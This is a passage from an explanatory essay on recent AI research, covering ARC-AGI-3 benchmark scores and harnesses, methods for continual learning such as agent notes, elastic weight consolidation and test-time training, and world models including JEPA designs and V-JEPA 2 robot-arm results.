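OpenAI had pushed for the change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. Sol also wrote a sixth as much, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its products.

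The model and the harness both made a large difference to Astra's score, so the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far. With the standard harness and no adapter, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With both settings on, Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, while Astra got almost everything right on the hidden ones.

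Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and leaves the model to decide for itself what to write down. It scored 99.9% with the kind of memory that OpenAI trained it to use. The higher score seems more relevant to whether AI can pick up an unfamiliar task, since a person playing a game also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

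Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. It should have had little or no private reasoning to keep at that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from preserving the history of the game.

Other harnesses add more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, repair it, and then use it to plan its moves. This applies program synthesis and a repair loop to a game. With Anthropic's models, Schema scored 99% in July. However, the games were public, so anyone could study them, and Zeng and colleagues reran the low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result for each.

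The foundation has good reason to distrust scores on public games. It tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a harness built by Duke University researchers who already knew three of the games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had put the right strategy for some games into the harness, and that strategy didn't transfer to others.

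Astra seems to need much less of this help. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the state of each game and for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. For tu93, it wrote a maze solver, then added separate programs for combat, for patrols, and for checking its predictions against the screen.

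### The 2026 contest

The large companies run their models in data centers at considerable expense. ARC Prize's yearly contest tests the same abilities on a small budget. Entries run offline, with no access to a commercial model, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 of computing for the puzzle contest's 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

The foundation announced this year's results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Three other teams passed the 85% target. Tufa Labs came second in ARC-AGI-2 and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, with Chen in second place. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

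*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the fullest account of a leading entry. Frieder's system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards, which use different hidden tasks from the final ranking. It runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. For the puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the games, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts so it can continue when its context fills up. The model's weights don't change during the games.

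Much of Frieder's work went into making the model fit on the permitted hardware. At the usual 16 bits per weight, its 176 billion weights would take up 352 gigabytes, far more than that hardware can hold. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored much of the rest at 3 bits per weight and retrained the model to make up for the lost precision. No single component explains the score.

Other successful entries also had a model write code and consult a record. A Tufa Labs entry built on a small open model that writes and runs Python won a mid-contest prize that ARC Prize announced for the games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the best paper prize for a method that keeps everything a model saw and did in a game and lets the model search that record with code.

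*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), whose system also competed offline, argues that smaller models are held back by perception, meaning the ability to see a grid of numbers as objects in space. The foundation had concluded in April that perception wasn't the limit, since Opus 4.6 could play some games very well once it had the right strategy. Both could be right, because Opus is much stronger than any model that fits on one graphics card.

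### Has the weakness gone, or were the tests too narrow?

There is a strong case that it has gone, at least for games like these. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, and Astra had no instructions. With the adapter and its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games.

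The human standard is also higher than the average person's score. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. So by September the large gap between people and AI in March had reversed, with Astra doing much better than a typical member of the public.

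People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Computing prices fall quickly, but for now the cost doesn't fit well with "easily" in Kahneman's question. Cost seems less of a problem for the puzzles, since the contest entries solve most of ARC-AGI-2 for less than a person would be paid for five minutes.

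However, the foundation suspects that developers had made its first two tests familiar to their models. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that pass, millions of times over, until hardly any puzzle is new to it. As evidence, the foundation points to Google's Gemini 3, which used the correct ARC color code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The games may have become familiar in a similar way. That would be harder because their rules vary much more, but a high score doesn't rule it out.

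The games are also simpler than the real world, as ARC Prize itself acknowledges. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing moves while the player thinks, and every game has a definite end. Astra's results are therefore good evidence about tasks that share these features. An AI that learns this way should easily work out how undocumented software behaves by trying it, or infer from three finished examples how a clerk converts invoices into spreadsheet rows. The results are much weaker evidence about running a kitchen, where mistakes are expensive and can't be undone.

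Chollet's definition raises another objection, because he wanted to take prior knowledge into account, and Astra's includes pretraining on far more text than anyone could read. Systems without such pretraining score much lower. Vakde's gets 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal mentions a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on this year's public leaderboard. By Chollet's definition, efficient learning is therefore still an open problem. Someone who just wants a new task done won't care much where the prior knowledge came from, but may care whether the skill lasts. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro got cheaper to run on tasks it had already seen, but not on new ones.

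In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization. It declines to call the model artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should arrive in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea, whereas the earlier tests only required discovering a rule that somebody had already written.

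## Learning from experience after training ends

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skills during use without losing old ones. GPT-6 Astra worked out how to play dozens of unfamiliar games, but playing them did not change its weights, so it can use what it learned in a later session only if the harness saves it. A new employee may be slow in her first week, but by her sixth month she knows which customers complain, which spreadsheet is wrong and whom to ask about it.

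The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the difference in a June 2025 essay by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after one mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next pupil to read before trying. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that freezing them protects users. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could easily make the model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erase some of its training. Freezing also makes safety testing simpler. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant that its developer trains, freezes, tests and releases. If it kept learning after release, the version in use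 six months later would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

### What notes and long contexts supply

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep everything in the context, but this takes a lot of memory. A transformer stores some numbers for every token so that attention can use them later. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) notes that this store grows in proportion to the length of the context and soon takes up more memory than the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs about 328 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, so a million tokens would take about 328 gigabytes, while the weights take about 140. Newer designs store less per token, but a million tokens is still only about 750,000 words, which a person could read in 50 hours.

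With retrieval, documents stay outside the context and a search program fetches the relevant passages. Alternatively, the model can write notes for later sessions to load. It must then predict what will be useful, and a wrong note can cause errors in every session that loads it.

Anthropic's remedy is "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May. Between tasks, Claude rereads the records of earlier sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and revises its notes. Anthropic offers this as a research preview, according to its *New in Claude Managed Agents*. It described its experiments in November, in *The components of agent memory* (2026). Anthropic's definition of memory excludes changes to the weights, as 凤凰网 notes.

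Several of the experiments used the video game *Pokémon Red*. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude once wrote down the wrong position for a building and kept falling into the same trap because of the note. Dreaming compared the note with the original record and corrected the note, and Claude later got past that part of the game.

An older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote 413 files of notes in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files, on strategy, plans and rules it had checked, and won four badges. Better notes presumably helped, but Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much they helped.

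Organizing notes seems to help most when an answer draws on several documents. On 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with search plus a wiki of linked notes, and 53% with search alone, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The wiki made no clear difference on a task where one document usually held the answer.

Saving more of an agent's past sessions doesn't necessarily improve its work. In *Agentics* (2026), theahura reports that letting agents search their past sessions didn't help on software tasks if they already had other sources of context. His company had built a product on the assumption that it would help, which makes the report more credible.

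### How much agents improve with practice

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything, since a strong model may do well from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice, once keeping its experience from earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

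The normalized gain is (*e* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*), where *e* is the average score with experience, *f* is the average score from a fresh start and *m* is the maximum. Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries when it starts fresh and 6 with experience. Its scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so with a maximum of 1 its gain is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%.

The best system, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context, gained 25.4% on average. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost twice as much as the best system. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

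Those results are from June, and newer models seem to do better. 杨 reports that on the database task, Sonnet 4.6 saved only untested guesses, while Opus 5 saved rules it had checked, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from their notes. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes a model's weights, so their results can't show whether such a method would work better than notes.

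*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), released in October, is closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one role. In one task, an agent works for a team whose chip uses an old processor design. The agent finds out which later bug fixes affect the chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and writes up the known faults for customers. Each assignment draws on the earlier ones.

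The best system, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed all five assignments in only 28 of the 120 tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. However, the scoring is strict, because an agent must satisfy every item on an assignment's checklist, which averages about 27 items. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time would pass only about 44% of assignments (0.97²⁷), and failing one assignment means failing all the later ones in the same task.

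The exam also didn't include a comparison run with the agents' memories erased between tasks, so a low score may mean that the agents were bad at the tasks rather than bad at learning from them. The gain that Asawa and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence about learning, although their tasks are less like a job.

### Why new training erases old skills

The obvious alternative to notes is to keep training the weights. But training a network on something new tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers described this problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

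A network with a single weight, *w*, can show how learning a new task erases an old one. If the error on task A is (*w* − 1)² and the error on task B is (*w* + 1)², training on A brings *w* to 1, where the error on A is 0. When training switches to B with a step size of 0.1, the slope is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, so the first step lowers *w* to 0.6. The next step lowers it to 0.28, and further steps bring it to −1. The error on B is then 0, but the error on A has risen from 0 to 4, because the updates used only the error on B and nothing kept *w* near 1.

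One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the old value. With a penalty of (*w* − 1)², the total to minimize is (*w* + 1)² + (*w* − 1)², or 2*w*² + 2. This is smallest at *w* = 0, where the error on each task is 1. A stronger penalty lowers the error on A but raises it on B. Tripling the penalty, for example, moves the minimum to *w* = 0.5, where the error is 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B.

With one weight, no setting is right for both tasks, but larger networks have spare weights. Suppose a second weight, *v*, has no effect on task A, and the error on B is (*w* + *v* + 1)². Starting from *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, ordinary training moves both weights equally, to *w* = 0 and *v* = −1, which solves B but raises the error on A to 1. If the penalty applies only to *w*, training leaves *w* at 1 and moves *v* to −2, and both errors are 0. So a network can avoid some forgetting if new learning can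 use weights that the old skills don't depend on.

### Protecting the old skills

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind applied this idea to large networks in 2017, with a method called elastic weight consolidation. When the network learns task B, the method minimizes

*L*_B + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *L*_B is the error on B, *w*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ estimates how strongly the network's answers on A depend on that weight. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and leaves the others free to change. A network trained this way on ten Atari games learned to play several of them without forgetting, which ordinary training couldn't do. It still did worse than ten separate networks.

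Replay is a simpler method, in which the developer mixes some old data with the new. In the one-weight example, equal amounts of A and B also give *w* = 0, so replay can't resolve a true conflict either. But it works well for large language models, where most of the old and new data is compatible. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated models by replaying old data and raising the step size again before gradually lowering it. The results matched retraining from scratch on all the data, with much less compute. About 5% old data was enough when the new text was also English, but they used 25% when it was German. A company that adapts somebody else's model may not have the old data to replay.

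Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an added module. A common type, the low-rank adapter, adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have only 65,536 numbers in total. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But something has to choose the right module for each request, and skills in separate modules don't easily combine.

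NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) describes a method for changing a model's knowledge without retraining it. The model stayed accurate across 1,000 edits and kept its general reasoning ability. The method would help keep a model up to date on a company's prices or staff, though correcting facts is easier than teaching a skill.

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks, one after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a single-layer network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least useful units to random values so that the network always has some fresh ones.

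### Weights that change during use

Other researchers have built the learning into the network itself. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues introduced layers whose weights change with every token the model reads, a form of test-time training. The layer turns each token into a key, *k*, and a value, *v*, and learns to produce the value from the key. If *W* stands for the layer's weights, the simplest version has the error (*Wk* − *v*)², and each token changes the weights by one step of ordinary training:

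*W* ← *W* − *η* × 2(*Wk* − *v*)*k*

For example, suppose the key, the value and *W* are single numbers. *W* starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 3 and *η* is 0.25. *W* is 1.5 after one reading and 2.25 after a second. When a later token has a similar key, the layer outputs something close to the stored value.

Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a short attention window and had it train some of its weights on the text as it read. These weights act as a memory that stays the same size however long the text is. At 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, and its predictions improved just as much with longer contexts. But the full-attention model was much better at retrieving one exact detail from a long text, probably because the weights keep only a compressed version of the text.

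The changes made by test-time training normally last only until the end of the text. *Continual Learning Exam* argues that this training contributes to continual learning only when the useful changes carry over to later sessions.

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) tries to connect short-term and long-term memory. It treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In its "continuum memory system", a block of weights θ with period *C* changes only once every *C* tokens:

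θ ← θ − *η* × (the sum of the slopes over the last *C* tokens)

The blocks update at different intervals and stay fixed in between. For example, one might update every 16 tokens, another every 1,000 and a third every million. The fastest block adapts to the current conversation, while the slowest changes too little during a single conversation to lose what it has stored.

Google built a model called Hope on this principle. With 1.3 billion weights, it averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a standard transformer of the same size. Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory during use, scored less than a point below Hope, so the different speeds may explain only a little of the gain. These tests are also weak evidence of how well a model would learn over months of use.

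Some later work uses the timescales without changing any weights. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a system with medium-term and long-term stores of past prompts and answers. The system found a usable stored answer for 47.7% of its test prompts. Reusing these answers saves computing, but the model doesn't learn anything from them.

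Learning in weights may have benefits beyond more efficient memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that it could form new abstractions, whereas learning from context mostly recombines what the model already has. The paper also says that no frontier model learns in its weights after training. Anthropic's memory system of November 2026 still relies entirely on files.

### Sutton and Silver's case for experience

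The best-known argument that AI should learn continually is "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an April 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know, and that developers have already used most of the best human data. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data, which improves as the agent does.

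Their agents would differ from chatbots in four ways. They would learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. They would act in the world as well as through text. Their rewards would come from the measurable consequences of their actions, and they would plan by predicting what those actions would do. For example, a health assistant could track a person's sleep and exercise through a wearable device for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked.

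Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. It is a good example of learning beyond human data but a weak example of learning from a stream of experience, because it worked on separate problems with a perfect checker and could start again at any time. Mathematical results from 2026 also give their argument mixed support. Models first trained on human text have now found proofs that no person had found, and reinforcement learning probably helped, but it took place before the models were released.

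Their later projects also support parts of the argument. In October 2025, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published a learning rule that a program had discovered from the experience of many simulated agents. It beat the best hand-designed rules on Atari games. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing learning from experience. In August 2025, Sutton presented a design called OaK, in which every part of an agent keeps learning and every weight has its own step size. OaK depends on reliable continual learning in deep networks, which Sutton acknowledges researchers don't yet have. Researchers haven't shown that an agent using either the discovered rule or OaK gets better at an ordinary job over months.

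Other groups are working on the same problem. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model (a learned predictor of how an environment will change) that adjusts while a robot is planning. It is meant to handle surprises, such as an object that weighs less than expected. ByteDance's AI group has released EdgeBench, a test of very long tasks. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that the group used EdgeBench to find a scaling law for agents that learn in real environments.

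### Are long contexts and frequent retraining enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that continual learning is a serious obstacle. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that broad training and learning within a long context might be enough for most of what people want from AI, and that a million tokens can hold days or weeks of human learning. Progress on the database task supports his view, since newer models learned more from their notes without their weights changing during use.

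Developers can also retrain more often. In June 2026 ByteDance released its Seed-Evolving model with weekly updates, according to DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026). In 2025 the code editor Cursor retrained its autocomplete model on users' reactions and replaced it several times a day. In the company's example, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

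Cursor's model does learn from use, but its case is unusually easy because users react within seconds and their millions of reactions all bear on one narrow skill. Frequent retraining also has an advantage over the way a person learns during a career. As Kahneman pointed out, AI systems can pool their experience, so one user's correction can improve the model for everyone.

Pooling works less well for knowledge that belongs to one workplace. A company may not want its competitors to benefit from what its agents learn, and a rule that is right in one office may be wrong in another. Training a separate model for each customer would avoid both problems, but someone would have to check every update for damage to old skills. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that some companies already build such checks into their update process. It also argues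 that learning makes economic sense, because a model that can't learn has to reread the same documents at the start of every session.

So far the evidence favors notes for anything a person could write down, such as a customer's address or the steps for closing the accounts. Whether notes can replace practice is much less clear when an expert can't fully explain what she knows. But reasoning also once seemed to need a new design and turned out not to, so the same may be true of this kind of learning.

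### What would become easy

If a method for continual learning succeeded, the clearest gain would be an assistant that learns one workplace over months. It could tell which of a factory's hundreds of daily alarms need a technician, because it had seen what followed earlier ones. A coding agent could maintain the same software for years and remember why the team had abandoned an earlier design. An editor could stop correcting the same mistake in the assistant's drafts after the third time, without working out the rule behind the correction and writing it down.

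Tutoring would change too. A good tutor who has taught a child for a year can tell careless mistakes from ones that show a misunderstanding. Notes can record each mistake, but she learned to tell them apart over hundreds of lessons, most of which she couldn't describe.

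## Predicting what happens in the physical world

Like Kahneman, LeCun thinks babies learn about the world by acting on it. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says most six-month-olds haven't yet worked out that every object falls, but ten-month-olds have. Between those ages, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another onto the floor and watch each one fall. A helium balloon fascinates the same baby because it doesn't fall.

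AI researchers call a learned predictor of this kind a world model. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind uses a small model of the world to try out actions before taking them. The term has since become rather vague. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the same article that people use it for whatever current AI lacks. LeCun defines it more narrowly, as a model that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. He calls such a model causal because it predicts the result of an intervention, though formal causal inference requires more.

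### Can a model get this from text?

LeCun thinks predicting text can't produce a good world model, partly because text is unusually easy to predict. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can assign a probability to every token. No model can list a probability for every possible video frame, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Much of what a video will show next also can't be inferred from the earlier frames. LeCun had worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping that a system that could predict video would understand how the world works. He was surprised that the same approach succeeded with text first.

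He also argues that a pure language model doesn't plan, because it produces one token after another and never searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. He accepts that some systems write many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a primitive kind of search and thinks systems should search in an abstract description of the world rather than in words. He says developers have to train a language model for every situation it will meet, which becomes absurdly expensive because there is always another unusual question.

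LeCun acted on this view when he left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling large language models a dead end in July. In September he told a computer vision conference that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

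Other researchers expect models built with existing methods to learn physics as they scale up. A model with the wrong physics, such as one in which dropped glasses float, will make worse predictions about both stories and videos, so training on enough of either should correct the error. Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind, told 蒋's source that the basic framework for robots already exists but still lacks data, computing and large-scale deployment. Many language models now take in images and video, as Triggs (2026) notes in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, so they no longer learn only from words.

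Some evidence suggests that a system can predict well even if its model of the world is bad. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to take a detour, which suggests that it had not learned a usable map. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that larger world models will be enough either, because people also reason about layers of causes and what other people are thinking.

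LeCun's complaint about unfamiliar situations looks weaker than it did a year ago, because GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of games it had never seen. In those games, language models sometimes wrote the rules as a program and used it to plan, in effect building a world model in code. But the games have exact rules that fit in a short program, and nobody can write down such rules for how a crumpled towel will move.

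### Predicting images or predicting descriptions

A generative world model predicts future images. The simplest version is trained to minimize the squared error of every pixel, but this works badly when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball is about to hit a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A pixel on the left-hand path will be 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. Predicting either 0 or 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. The network therefore predicts a faint ball on both sides, even though the real ball will go only one way.

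Current generative models avoid the blur by sampling one possible future on each run. Many use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sharp image appears. The model still has to produce every leaf and reflection, including those that don't matter for the task.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher whose company World Labs builds such models, thinks these details are worth learning. In an essay quoted in AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), she says world models learn the structure of space and time, including how light behaves, how a place looks from viewpoints nobody has photographed and what happens when things are pushed. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. It can generate up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path, or reconstruct a real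 place from a few photographs. World Labs says Atlas improves with more computing and expects this to continue.

These models produce impressive videos, but a video can look right and still get the physics wrong. 蒋 describes World Labs' earlier product, Marble, as essentially a 3D video generator, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 as a video game simulator. Dreamer 4 is closer to what LeCun means by a world model. It learned to predict the game *Minecraft* from recordings of people playing, then practised in its own simulation of the game until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions in a randomly generated world.

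LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two networks. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and a predictor takes the current encoding and an action and predicts the encoding of the next image. A simple version appears in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted encoding *ẑ* and the actual one *z*:

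*L* = Σ (*ẑ*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

If the predicted encoding is (2, 1.5) and the actual one is (3, 1), the error is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25. Because the encoder learns together with the predictor, it can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of each molecule.

The abstract description that a JEPA predicts can be larger than the original image, though people often call it compressed. LeWorldModel reduces an image to 192 numbers, but Meta's larger V-JEPA 2 turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, or about 197,000 color values, into about 360,000 numbers.

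The two designs are also more alike than LeCun's criticism suggests. Hafner told 蒋's source that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space. He doubts that a model should throw away as much detail as a JEPA does. Randall Balestriero, a computer scientist at Brown University who has worked with LeCun on JEPAs, acknowledges that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information a model keeps is the useful part.

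### How a model can cheat, and how to stop it

Researchers call it collapse when a JEPA's encoder gives every image the same encoding. This is an easy way to make the error zero, because the predictor can then always be right.

For example, suppose the world is only the position of a block, and the encoder multiplies that position by *c*. If the predictor misjudges the position by 0.2, the squared error is (0.2*c*)². That is 0.04 when *c* is 1, 0.0004 when *c* is 0.1, and 0 when *c* is 0. Training will therefore shrink *c* to reduce the error, even though the predictions are no more accurate and a robot can't plan with encodings that are all alike.

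V-JEPA 2 prevents this by keeping a second copy of the encoder to supply the correct answers. The copy's weights follow a running average of the main encoder's weights, and training doesn't adjust them to reduce the error, so the main encoder can't quickly change the answers to match its own predictions. This works well in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that researchers don't fully understand why.

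Another solution is to train the encoder first and then freeze it. This prevents collapse, but the encoder can't then learn to represent something new that matters for the robot's task.

LeWorldModel trains both networks together and adds a penalty:

*L* = *L*_pred + λ × *R*

Here *L*_pred is the prediction error, λ is 0.1, and *R* measures how far the encodings are from a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in all directions. To compute *R*, the training program projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and compares each set of projected numbers with a bell curve. If every image had the same encoding, each set would contain one number repeated, and *R* would be large.

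The method has only one setting that needs tuning, compared with six for the closest earlier method. But it did worse than competing methods in the simplest test, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because a few numbers are enough to describe the scene, while the penalty forces the encodings to spread over all 192.

### Planning with a world model

A robot can use the same trained model for many goals, because the goal enters only when it plans. The procedure is roughly this:

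1. Encode the current camera image and a photograph of the goal.
2. Draw a large number of action sequences at random.
3. For each sequence, predict the encoding after the first action, feed it back in to predict the encoding after the second, and so on.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between its final predicted encoding and the encoding of the goal.
5. Draw new sequences close to the best ones, and repeat this several times.
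6. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, take a new image and start again.

Suppose a gripper is at 0 cm, the goal is at 5 cm, and the gripper can move up to 3 cm at a time. A program draws three random plans of two moves each: (+1, +1), (−2, +3) and (+3, +1). They end at 2, 1 and 4 cm, which is 3, 4 and 1 cm from the goal. The third ends closest, so the program draws more plans like it and finds (+3, +2), which ends at the goal. The robot carries out the +3, but slips and only reaches 2.6 cm. Because it looks again before the next move, its new plan starts from 2.6 cm and can correct for the slip.

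Looking only one step ahead is fast, but it fails when the robot has to move away from the goal first, for example to get around a toaster. Longer plans allow detours but are harder to find, because with ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans. Errors also build up, since each prediction starts from the previous one. To solve this, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail.

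### Results with robot arms

The best-known test of this approach is *V-JEPA 2* by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta. They first trained an encoder of up to a billion weights on over a million hours of internet video. They hid part of each video and had the model predict the encoding of the hidden part. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. In both stages they measured the error as the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance.

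The researchers tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

| Task (average of two labs) | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
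| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In one of the labs, the researchers also used Cosmos, Nvidia's generative video model, to plan the robot's actions, after training it further on robot data. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task. It took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and examined ten times as many candidates, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times as fast per candidate. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, credits JEPAs' success at planning to predicting encodings while taking actions into account.

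The results are good for so little robot data, but the robot had a lot of help. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

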